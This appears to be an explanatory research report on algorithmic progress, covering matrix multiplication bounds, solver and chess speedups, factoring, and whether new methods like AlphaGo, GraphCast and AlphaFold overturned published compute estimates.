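In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The proof did not construct an algorithm, but Pass (2026) soon did in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Pass's method repeatedly applies a fixed identity to blocks, as Strassen's does, but the identity is far larger, and the exponent can be as close to 9/4 as desired. In *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*, Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) extended the proof to every number system in which division works. They also showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients could give an exponent below 9/4, but left open whether a different approach might.

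On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no algorithm for matrix multiplication can have an exponent below 9/4. The proof, explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026), starts by supposing that a faster algorithm exists. Such an algorithm could repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separately proved minimum, which is a contradiction. The exponent is therefore exactly 9/4, and there can be no further class change for exact matrix multiplication by ordinary arithmetic.

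The theorem also shows that, for every n, multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. At n = 10,000 that is 500 million, compared with 250 million under the earlier lower bound of about 2.5n². The theorem settles a question more than 50 years old, but at this size it only doubles the proven minimum. The schoolbook method uses a trillion multiplications, still 2,000 times the new minimum.

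### Conjectured lower bounds

Researchers sometimes assume a lower bound that nobody can prove. Two such assumptions concern 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook algorithms take about n² and n³ steps, respectively. After decades of failed attempts to lower these exponents, many computer scientists assumed they were optimal and used that assumption to argue, by reduction, that other problems were hard too. If a faster algorithm for problem B would give a faster one for 3SUM, then B is probably hard.

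Both assumptions turned out to be false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that solves 3SUM in n^1.9992 steps and shortest paths in n^2.9995. Known reductions turn both problems into computing a few selected entries of the product of two long, thin matrices. Earlier methods computed either the whole product or the selected entries one at a time. The new algorithm starts the recursive calculation for the whole product but follows only the branches needed for the selected entries.

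Proofs that apply to restricted kinds of algorithm still stand. For example, any method for 3SUM that only checks the signs of simple combinations of three input numbers needs on the order of n² checks. This bound doesn't apply to the new algorithm because it uses other operations on the numbers. The conjecture was based on decades of failed attempts, which turned out to be much weaker evidence than a proof, even though the problems were among the most heavily studied in the field.

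The reductions also carry the gain over to other problems. Alman and Vassilevska Williams list dozens that now have better growth rates, including comparing tree-shaped data and several versions of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. Class changes in different families are therefore not independent, and a simple average of improvements per family does not reflect this.

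### Large and negligible class changes

These results are all class changes, but their gains differ enormously. The next table compares the gains, ignoring leading constants. For matrices, n is the number of rows, and for shortest paths it is the number of points in the network.

| Problem and change in exponent | Gain at n = 1,000 | Gain at n = 10,000 | Gain at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 2 to 1.9992 | 1.006 | 1.007 | 1.011 |
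| Shortest paths, 3 to 2.9995 | 1.003 | 1.005 | 1.007 |
| Matrix multiplication, 2.371 to 2.25 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Matrix multiplication, 3 to 2.25 | 178 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Run with the largest sum, 3 to 1 | 1 million | 100 million | 1 trillion |

For 3SUM, the saving at a million inputs is about 1%. It would not reach a factor of two until n was around 10³⁷⁶, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Earlier researchers had sped up 3SUM by factors that depend on the logarithm of n. Those gains leave the exponent at 2, but dividing the work by log₂ n even once would cut it 20-fold at a million inputs. At any practical size, a change in the exponent can therefore save much less work than an improvement that leaves the exponent alone.

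Leading constants make the new algorithms even less practical. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call the constants in theirs "enormous", though they expect that others can improve the exponents. In the simplest version of their matrix algorithm, the thin matrices must have at least four columns and 4¹⁸ (about 69 billion) rows.

Maier expects no change to practical computing from the proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. Pass calls the new algorithm "galactic", meaning that it would be faster only on impossibly large inputs. If its leading constant were a million times that of the schoolbook method, the two would take equally long on matrices with 100 million rows and columns. Storing one such matrix at eight bytes per entry takes 80 petabytes. Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication, so a usable algorithm with this exponent would directly reduce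 the compute needed for training.

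## How much of the speedup in solvers and chess programs came from software?

Running times and playing strength, unlike counts of worst-case steps, reflect every kind of software improvement. They also depend on the computer, so researchers run old and new programs on the same machine to isolate the effect of the software.

### Grötschel's production plan

Linear programming means choosing quantities to minimise cost or maximise profit, when the cost or profit and all the limits are weighted sums of those quantities. In 2010, the US President's science advisers cited data on linear solvers from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert in Berlin. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a 43-million-fold speedup. Grötschel attributed a factor of about 1,000 to processors and 43,000 to algorithms.

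*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) describes the test behind these numbers. In late 2002, the 1988 version of CPLEX, a commercial solver, took 29.8 days to run on a 2 GHz Pentium 4. On the same type of processor, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59 seconds, so the software speedup of about 43,500 times was measured directly. The 82-year figure is the 29.8 days scaled to a computer 1,000 times slower. All three versions used the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig invented in 1947 and which moves from corner to corner of the region of permitted solutions. The whole software gain therefore came from carrying out the same basic method better.

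One model is still weak evidence about solvers in general. This one was large, with 1.6 million variables and 400,000 constraints, and large models tend to gain most. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that between 1997 and 2001 CPLEX became 2.3 times faster on average over 677 models, but more than 20 times faster on models with over 500,000 constraints. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, thinks it very likely that Grötschel chose the example because its speedup was large. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes a broader test, in which algorithms gave an average speedup of 3,300 times between 1988 and 2004 and machines gave 1,600 times. The software gain was therefore about twice the hardware gain, compared with 43 times in Grötschel's example.

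### Linear and mixed-integer solvers

Progress in linear programming was uneven. According to Bixby, simplex programs hardly changed from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, and most people thought the method had matured. In 1979, Leonid Khachiyan found the first polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming. This was a class change, but the algorithm had little practical use and programmers soon abandoned it. Narendra Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm had a better growth rate and also worked in practice. It led to barrier methods, which cut through the interior of the permitted region, and revived interest in the simplex algorithm, which unexpectedly kept pace. The 3,300-fold gain followed. Progress then slowed again, and *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) reports little improvement after 2004.

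In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of factories a company opens. Solvers start by ignoring this rule and solving the easier linear problem. If the answer is 3.5 factories, they split the problem into one branch with at most 3 and another with at least 4. They keep splitting, and discard any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far. They also add cutting planes, which are constraints that rule out fractional answers but no whole-number ones. On one supply-chain problem in Bixby's slides, the 1997 version of CPLEX examined 489,870 branches, while the 2007 version examined 12.

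Estimates of the average gain differ by a factor of more than 400. Bixby tested CPLEX versions from 1991 to 2007 on 1,852 real problems and calculated a total speedup of 29,530 times. Koch and colleagues cite a study by Andrea Lodi that compared the same first and last versions on 1,734 problems and found a speedup of 67.9 times.

The time limit probably explains much of the gap. The 1991 version solved only 15% of the 1,852 problems within 30,000 seconds. If a problem that would have taken a year counts as 30,000 seconds, the old version looks far better than it was. Bixby multiplied the gains between successive versions, which reduces this distortion because successive versions are closer in ability. But the product may not match the speedup on any one problem, since the gain at each step can come from different problems. Bixby also ran Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, and *Measuring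 the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* points out that this gave him an incentive to show large progress.

### Faster answers and newly solvable problems

Koch and colleagues measured speed and solvability separately. For each problem, they compared the fastest solver from around 2001 with the fastest from around 2020 on the same modern computer. They measured the hardware gain by running one old program on both a Pentium III and the modern computer.

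| | Linear | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that both generations solved within a day | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |
| Speedup from algorithms | 9 | 50 |
| The same, per year | 12% | 22% |
| Speedup from hardware | 20 | 20 |
| Combined speedup | 180 | 1,000 |

The factor of 50 describes only the problems that the old solvers could finish. Every old solver failed on 149 of the 240 mixed-integer problems in a 2017 benchmark set, even with a full day on a modern computer. The new solvers solved these in a geometric mean of 104 seconds. Nobody knows how long the old solvers would have needed, so these problems have no definite speedup factor.

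Koch and colleagues also showed how easily an analyst could produce an arbitrary speedup figure by choosing how to count unsolved problems. If each unsolved problem is counted as taking exactly the time limit, the average speedup on the benchmark is 37 with a one-hour limit and 335 with a 24-hour limit. If each is counted as taking 100 times the 24-hour limit, the average speedup is 8,125.

Faster hardware would probably not have let the old solvers finish many of the 149 problems. Giving them twelve times as long, 24 hours instead of 2, let them solve only 14 more. According to Koch and colleagues, a hard problem typically first becomes solvable because of a better algorithm. Better algorithms and hardware then both reduce the time it takes, and once it is easy, any further gains come mostly from hardware. Progress on a single problem can therefore include one enormous jump, while the average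 over hundreds of problems rises smoothly.

These figures may flatter the new solvers, because developers had tuned them on the same benchmark problems.

### The time leap experiment

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared hardware and software by running three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a computer from 2019, and three solvers from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from 1999. SAT, or satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table shows the average number of problems solved, and also includes the old solvers on the old computer and the new solvers on the new one.

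| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old computer narrowly beat old software on the new one. When a problem counted as solved if any program in the group solved it, the two groups of programs tied at 124 problems each.

Software has no single "share" of the progress, because its contribution depends on the hardware. The table also shows that new solvers add 41 problems on the old computer but 111 on the new one. Part of this difference depends on how many test problems happen to lie near the time limit, but some of it probably comes from the design of the solvers. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 competition, solved 77 problems on the old computer and 195 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. By contrast, the 1996 solver Grasp solved 73 problems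 on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, despite twenty years of hardware improvements.

The experiment leaves out the effect of conflict-driven clause learning, which may have been the field's largest advance, because all six solvers already used some form of it. Until the late 1990s, the leading solvers guessed values for variables and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. A clause-learning solver works out which guesses caused the contradiction and adds a rule against that combination, so it does not repeat the mistake elsewhere. To compare the two approaches, Fichte and colleagues ran programs that Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style. On the 2019 computer, with the same preprocessing, the backtracking program solved 45 problems and the clause-learning program solved 104.

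Bixby made the same comparison for mixed-integer programming, and estimated that 2017 software on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times faster than 1991 software on a 2017 machine. His estimate relies on multiplying the speedups between software versions, so a direct test might give a much smaller number.

### Chess

Chess programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a 200-point advantage means an expected score of about 76%. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* describes a test that limited the modern program Stockfish 8 to the computing power of a 1997 desktop computer. Its rating fell from about 3,400 to about 3,000. In 1997, IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Stockfish would have reached his level on an ordinary 1994 computer, according to the same analysis. This puts the lag between adequate hardware and adequate software at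 about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute. The gap was smaller in a comparison with Fritz, the 1995 world computer champion, whose title Stockfish could have won with about a fiftieth of the compute.

Testing an old program on a new computer is harder. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, played 1,000 games against Stockfish and lost them all. Modern hardware did not close the gap, but losing every game doesn't show how large the gap is. Published ratings are 2,415 for Rebel on a 90 MHz Pentium and 3,544 for Stockfish 13, but the difference reflects both software and hardware.

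Grace found that the best chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, with roughly half coming from hardware. The split is uncertain because estimates of hardware's contribution vary widely. In the 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other and found that searching one level deeper was worth about 200 points, up to a rating of 2,000. Searching one level deeper requires about six times the speed, so each doubling of speed would be worth 77 points. Grace's analysis of a 2008 hardware change on a Swedish rating list suggests 0 to 30 points per doubling at higher ratings.

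Chess programs improved smoothly from the 1960s until the late 2000s. Then, on one list that held hardware constant, two releases of Rybka, in 2006 and 2008, produced large jumps, while twelve other changes of leader made little difference.

### Six domains

Grace collected similar records for six areas of computing. The table lists chess and Go separately.

| Domain | Pace | Contribution of software | Pattern |
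|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 5–15% a year | Nearly all; hardware changed little | Varies widely by problem |
| Chess | 50 Elo points a year | About half | Smooth until the late 2000s |
| Go | One rank a year | About half | Fairly steady |
| Factoring | 5.5 digits a year | Unclear | Fairly steady |
| Physics simulations | Exponential speedup | About half | Unclear |
| Mixed-integer programming | Doubling every year | All; hardware apparently fixed | Some releases gained over five times as much as others |
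| Machine learning | Diminishing gains in accuracy | No estimate | Mostly small steps |

Grace concluded that gains from algorithms were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, and that most improvements were incremental. Gains varied widely between problems. Among 189 satisfiability problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, some took almost as long two years later, others took almost no time, and every outcome in between was about equally common. Solvers improved by 24% a year on problems that had taken over 100 seconds, compared with 9% on those that had taken less than a second.

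Grace warns that the sample probably overstates typical progress, because people notice and measure fields that are improving fast. The physics figures, for example, come from a document that argued for more funding. According to that document, between 1970 and 1995 simulations of magnetic materials (model spin systems) gained three orders of magnitude from hardware and seven from algorithms.

### A class change without a jump

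Factoring means finding the prime numbers that multiply together to give a large number. The record for the largest number factored grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222 by about 2010. Researchers used about 10,000 times as much computing per record by the end of that period as in 1990, so Grace could not say how much of the growth came from algorithms.

During this period, mathematicians developed the number field sieve, which was a class change. The earlier quadratic sieve takes roughly exp(√(ln N × ln ln N)) steps. The number field sieve takes roughly

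exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The power of ln N in the exponent falls from a half to a third, so the advantage grows with the size of the number. These formulas leave out smaller terms that matter in practice, but they show this trend.

| Digits in N | Gain from the number field sieve |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.35 |
| 130 | 1.3 |
| 222 | 80 |
| 300 | 2,400 |

The new method is slower at 100 digits and matches the old one at around 125. Researchers had little reason to switch until the record numbers were about that long. Switching saved almost nothing at first, and the savings grew gradually as the numbers got longer. This helps explain how the record could rise by a fairly steady 5.5 digits a year even as the algorithm changed class. A smooth trend is therefore not evidence that every improvement was small.

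### Why did algorithms keep pace with hardware?

In 2013, the economist Robin Hanson asked why algorithms had improved at roughly the same rate as hardware. Huge companies make chips through coordinated research, while small groups and individuals write most algorithms, so he saw no obvious reason for the rates to fall within a factor of two of each other. He considered several explanations:

- Both are digital technologies, which allow unusually formal reasoning. But many other digital technologies improve more slowly.
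- Both fields benefit from better software tools, although experts in neither field give this much weight.
- Better algorithms drive hardware design, which did not match what Hanson had heard about the chip industry.
- Better hardware drives algorithms, because it lets researchers test more ideas. It can also make known algorithms worthwhile if their overheads were too high for small machines.

Hanson found the last explanation the most plausible. If it is right, algorithms that do one step at a time should improve more slowly once individual processors stop getting much faster, while parallel algorithms should keep improving.

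The history of solvers gives this idea some support. Bixby writes that new computers around 1970 let programmers try methods that would have been unworkable on earlier machines. Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors in 2020, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) credits these processors with some of the continuing progress in linear programming. Mixed-integer solvers, however, kept improving after processor speeds levelled off. Koch and colleagues say that hardware and algorithms now work against each other there, because new chips help by processing more branches at once, while new algorithms leave fewer branches to process.

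The match between software and hardware gains may also be weaker than it looks, because Hanson's examples came from fields where someone had thought progress worth measuring. In Sherry and Thompson's sample of algorithm families from textbooks, most improved much more slowly than hardware for problems with a million items.

### How many steps, and how large?

The release history of Gurobi's mixed-integer solver is the clearest record of individual steps. Bixby lists six successive speedups between 2009 and 2017, of 2.2, 1.9, 1.3, 1.7, 1.9 and 2.5 times, which multiply to about 43. Measured by logarithms, since the gains multiply, the largest step contributed 24% of the total, not much more than the 17% expected if all six had been equal. The sizes are approximate, because two years earlier Bixby had put the total for the first five steps at 27.6, compared with 17.6 in the later talk.

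CPLEX had larger steps between 1991 and 2007, but none much above tenfold on Bixby's chart. On a logarithmic scale, a tenfold step would be about 22% of the total 29,530-fold speedup. Bixby labels the 1998 advance "Mined Theoretical Backlog". Researchers had been publishing ideas for cutting planes since the 1950s, but commercial solvers made little use of them until CPLEX's developers added many at once. The 1998 jump therefore came from programmers adopting decades of separate discoveries, not from a breakthrough that year.

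Each release also combines many smaller changes, and nobody can cleanly separate their contributions to the speedup. Koch and colleagues explain that one simplification often makes another more effective, while switching off a component may make little difference because other components compensate. They add that each new idea helps a smaller subset of problems than the one before.

Replacements of the core method are rare compared with these frequent small gains. Each field has had about one over several decades: barrier methods in linear programming, clause learning in satisfiability and the number field sieve in factoring. The number field sieve left the trend in factoring almost unchanged, while clause learning cut the time for one satisfiability problem in Grace's data from 311 seconds with a 1994 solver to 0.02 seconds with a 1996 one.

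## How often has a new method overturned an estimate of the compute needed?

A new method matters most to forecasters when it makes a published compute estimate irrelevant. Because it is easy to read too much into famous cases, this section tests them against three strict conditions. Someone must have published an estimate of the compute needed to reach a goal, a different method must then have reached the same goal with far less, and the saving must remain after including easily overlooked compute, such as that used for training and producing data. Of the usual candidates (Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction), only Go comes close to meeting all three conditions.

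### Go

In Go, two players place stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory. A player has about 200 legal moves per turn, nearly ten times as many as in chess. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build the chess computer Deep Blue, argued in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that brute-force search would win at Go as it had at chess. He also estimated how fast the computer would have to be.

Hsu thought that known ways of skipping unpromising lines would keep the tree of possible moves in Go about as small as in chess. Judging the position at the end of each line would take far more computation, because a chess program can count pieces but a Go program has to work out which stones the opponent can capture. Hsu estimated that each judgement would require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 extra positions. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, so the top of the range comes to 200 trillion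 a second. He expected hardware to pass 100 trillion within ten years and thought that would be enough to beat any human, though his "gut feeling" was that one trillion would do.

*Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) had already described a different method. Its program, Crazy Stone, judges a position by playing random games from it to the end and averaging the results, so nobody has to write rules for judging positions. It plays more of these games through the moves that look best, and stores a growing tree of the positions it visits. Running on one PC and playing on a small 9 × 9 board, Crazy Stone won 25% of games against an established program, GNU Go, with 4 minutes per game and 36% with 16 minutes. Coulom doubted that searching the whole board this way was reasonable at 19 × 19, but his later talk, *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go*,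 records that another Monte Carlo program, MoGo, won on the full board in 2007.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) added neural networks to this search. AlphaGo's policy network, trained on 30 million positions from human games, learned to predict expert moves so the search could concentrate on them. Its value network, trained on 30 million positions from games the program played against itself, learned to estimate who was winning. One evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate as playing out games with the program's strongest policy, and took 15,000 times less computation.

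The table lists the chips each program used while playing. GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Program | Chips used in play | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone, 2006 | One PC | Won a 9 × 9 tournament |
| AlphaGo, October 2015 | 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs | Beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 |
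| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | Beat the March 2016 version 100–0 |

AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, less than a billionth of Hsu's 100 trillion. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because running large neural networks on a position takes far more computation than a chess-style evaluation. Comparing arithmetic operations is fairer. A first-generation TPU could do up to 92 trillion simple operations a second, so AlphaGo's 48 could do about 4.4 × 10¹⁵. If Hsu's machine had needed 1,000 operations per position, it would have done 10¹⁷ operations a second at 100 trillion positions a second, 23 times as many as AlphaGo. At one trillion positions a second, it would have done 10¹⁵, fewer than AlphaGo. AlphaGo Zero used fewer operations than Hsu's machine would have at either speed, by factors of about 270 and 3.

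Training also takes compute, but only once. Training the networks in the 2015 version took six weeks on 50 GPUs, or roughly 10²¹ operations, which Hsu's faster machine would perform in about three hours. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, needed much more. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts its training compute at 300,000 times that of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, which makes it about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. On the same assumptions, Hsu's faster machine would use that much in about 40 five-game matches. The program still saves compute overall if people play it often enough.

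AlphaGo's strength came partly from hardware. Brundage (2016) points out in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that its rating rose from about 2,200 to well over 3,000 as DeepMind gave it more chips, and that with a single GPU it was only slightly stronger than the best earlier programs. But the new method clearly contributed too. Without doing any search, a version of the policy network that had also trained by self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program that simulated 100,000 games per move.

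Go therefore passes the test against the figure Hsu worked out, but only barely against his guess. Nobody built the brute-force machine, so either figure may have been wrong even for brute force. Although Hsu was wrong about the method and the compute needed, he was right about the date. He expected a champion-level machine within ten years, and it took nine. Brundage also reports that Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the strength of Go programs in 2011 and missed by only one year.

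### Weather forecasting

Physical weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them, a few minutes at a time. Halving the width of the boxes quadruples their number and halves the time step, so the model takes about eight times as much computation.

*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learns from past weather instead. GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its state now and six hours ago, and makes a ten-day forecast in 40 such steps. This takes less than a minute on one TPU, whereas DeepMind says a conventional forecast can take hours on a supercomputer with hundreds of machines. GraphCast was more accurate than the leading physical model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather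 Forecasts, on 90% of 1,380 measures. The centre has run its own learned model, AIFS, alongside the physical one since February 2025, and says an AIFS forecast uses about a thousandth of the energy of a physical one.

GraphCast's training took about four weeks on 32 TPUs, or 1.3 million chip-minutes. If a physics-based forecast uses 200 machines for an hour, and one machine counts as one chip, the training used as much compute as about 110 such forecasts. A centre that runs two a day would save that much compute in under two months by switching to GraphCast.

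Producing the training data took more compute. GraphCast learned from 39 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European centre made by repeatedly running a physical model and correcting it with observations. One pass through 39 years covers as many days as about 1,400 ten-day forecasts. ERA5's grid boxes are about 31 km wide, compared with 9 km in the centre's best forecasts, so each simulated day takes roughly a fortieth of the compute, and one pass takes only as much as about 35 full-resolution forecasts. Fitting the observations takes many passes. If it took the equivalent of 100, the total would be about 3,500 forecasts, or nearly five years of two a day. That is a lot of compute for one model, but the centre made ERA5 for other purposes, and it is used to train many learned models.

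Learned weather models also depend on physical simulation in daily use. GraphCast and AIFS start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather that a physical model helps to produce, so they replace only the forecasting step.

Judged by the usual accuracy scores, learned weather models solve the same problem as the physical model. In other respects GraphCast's problem is easier. It predicts fewer quantities on a coarser grid, and it tends to blur forecasts when the outcome is uncertain because its training penalises squared errors. Hurricanes are especially hard because 31 km boxes smooth out the strongest winds. Google DeepMind trained its hurricane model on storm observations as well as reconstructed weather. The company reports that this model forecasts storm tracks more accurately on average than the European centre's ensemble, a set of physical forecasts run from slightly different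 starting conditions.

The compute saving is real, but the case is weak on the first part of the test. Forecasters could estimate how much compute a finer grid would need, but GraphCast did not deliver a finer grid, and such an estimate doesn't give the least compute that a given accuracy requires.

### Protein structure prediction

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In 1999, IBM announced Blue Gene, a supercomputer project to simulate folding atom by atom. *Blue Gene: A vision for protein science using a petaflop supercomputer* (Allen, Almasi and colleagues, 2001) estimated the compute this would need. Folding might take 100 microseconds, and each simulated step covers about a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a run needs about 10¹¹ steps. Each step involves about 10⁹ interactions between atoms, and each interaction takes about 1,000 instructions.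 Simulating one protein would therefore take about 10²³ instructions, or about three years on a machine that executes 10¹⁵ instructions a second.

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind neural network, predicts a protein's final shape from its sequence of amino acids and from related sequences in other species. The related sequences help because positions that tend to mutate together are often close together in the folded protein. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the network trained for about 11 days on 128 TPU cores. Even at the chips' top speed, that is less than 10²² FLOP. A prediction for a chain of 256 amino acids takes a little over half a minute on one GPU, or at most about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is 20 million times less than IBM's figure. Even with training included, the first prediction takes less than a tenth of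 the compute needed for one simulated folding.

The main hidden cost is laboratory work. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had determined experimentally over several decades. The Protein Data Bank values its archive at roughly $100,000 per structure, and at that rate replacing the 170,000 would cost about $17 billion. A forecaster who counted only FLOP would miss nearly all of this cost, and the method would not have been available in a field without such an archive.

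The bigger difficulty is that the two methods do different things. IBM wanted to learn how proteins fold, and a simulation follows the chain through every intermediate shape, while AlphaFold predicts only the final one. In 2011, researchers at D. E. Shaw Research used a special-purpose supercomputer to simulate 12 small proteins folding and unfolding, which AlphaFold cannot do. Many biologists mainly need the final shape, so a method for this easier task was useful, but it did not reduce the compute needed for the task IBM had estimated. Researchers who wanted only the final shape were mostly using statistical methods long before AlphaFold, and those were the methods AlphaFold beat.

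This could easily happen with forecasts of AI. If an anchor is an estimate of the compute needed to imitate the brain, and a system that needs less compute does most of what people wanted from the imitation, whether the anchor was wrong depends on which goal the forecaster had in mind.

### A claimed break that shrank

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the Singapore company Sapient released in June 2025, looked like a similar breakthrough in reasoning. It had only 27 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model, and Sapient reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle in that test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Sapient credited the result to a design inspired by the brain, with a slow module for planning and a fast one for details.

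ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested the model on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32%, which it still considers impressive for the size, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The team then ran ablations, removing or replacing one component at a time:

- An ordinary Transformer of the same size, put in place of the two modules, came within about 5 percentage points without any tuning. HRM also used more compute than this Transformer, which may explain part of the gap.
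- An outer loop, which feeds the model's answer back in for another attempt, mattered much more. One round of refinement added 13 points, and allowing eight passes instead of one doubled the score.
- Training only on the example pairs from the 400 evaluation puzzles, and leaving out 560 other puzzles, still gave 31%.

HRM is small, but it does a different and narrower task than a language model that gets a new puzzle in its prompt. HRM identifies each puzzle by a learned code and cannot attempt a puzzle whose code it has not trained on. In effect, it learns a separate small program for each test puzzle from that puzzle's examples. Its parameter count also doesn't reflect the cost of this training. The full run on 100 hidden puzzles took over nine hours and cost about $150.

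Some of the gain held up in a successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, which ARC Prize reports reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with 7 million parameters. So very small networks can do well on these puzzles, but the brain-inspired hierarchy was not the main reason. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) also ask how much of the successor's score comes from the architecture, and how much from extra computation at test time or from assumptions specific to the puzzles. Nobody had published an estimate of the compute these puzzles needed, so neither model could overturn one.

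### Looking for a base rate

A handful of cases is too few to estimate how often such breaks happen. The nearest thing to a base rate comes from AI Impacts, a research group that looked for sudden jumps across the history of technology. It measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a quantity that grows by two units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years. That rise would have taken 100 years at the previous rate, so the jump is 95 years.

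The group examined 38 trends. In 20 of them it found at least one jump of more than ten years, and in 15 at least one of more than a century. Many of these trends were too noisy or sparse for a jump to mean much. Counting only clear departures from a well-established trend, 12 of the 38 had a jump of over a century, and ten events caused them all. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists the ten:

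- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range gun of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missiles
- a high-temperature superconductor

None of them is an algorithm. The only two trends that concerned AI were the rating of the best chess programs and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012. Neither had a jump of even ten years, though the contest had only two years of earlier results.

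Averaged over the trends, clear jumps of a century's worth of progress occurred at a rate of about 0.1% a year. That rate is probably too high for technology in general because of how the trends were chosen. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers collected about 90 suggestions of sudden progress, partly by offering a bounty, and followed up the ones for which they could find data. They describe the resulting sample as heavily skewed towards large jumps.

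Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Sempere judged that 12 had a big jump, and guessed that about four (8%, compared with 32%) would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. These were quick personal judgements, mostly based on encyclopedia entries. Of the eight technologies that AI Impacts had already studied, Sempere thought seven had plausibly had a big jump, while AI Impacts had found big jumps in only three.

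Neither rate can be applied directly to compute estimates, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of progress, and Sempere's estimate of four in 50 uses the same standard. At the opening example's growth of about 11-fold a year, a method that cut the requirement 1,000-fold would bring a capability forward by only about three years. AI Impacts would not count that as a large jump, but the compute estimate would be wrong by a factor of 1,000. Even a ten-year jump would require cutting the requirement by a factor of about 30 billion. New methods could therefore overturn compute estimates often even if century-sized jumps are rare.

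The jumps can also have causes other than a better method. One commenter on Sempere's post attributes AlphaGo's apparent leap to a sudden increase in resources, which forecasters can model separately. Other jumps happen when a technology crosses a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they had enough range, so the record jumped about fourfold in 1919. Grace notes that people watching the trend in rockets could have predicted the similar jump from ballistic missiles.

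### Why remembered breakthroughs mislead

People remember Go because the outcome was surprising, but few remember an estimate that turned out to be roughly right or a promised shortcut that never worked. Suppose researchers publish 200 compute estimates and new methods overturn four of them. If people remember all four but only two of the other 196, two thirds of the estimates they remember were overturned, while the true rate is 2%.

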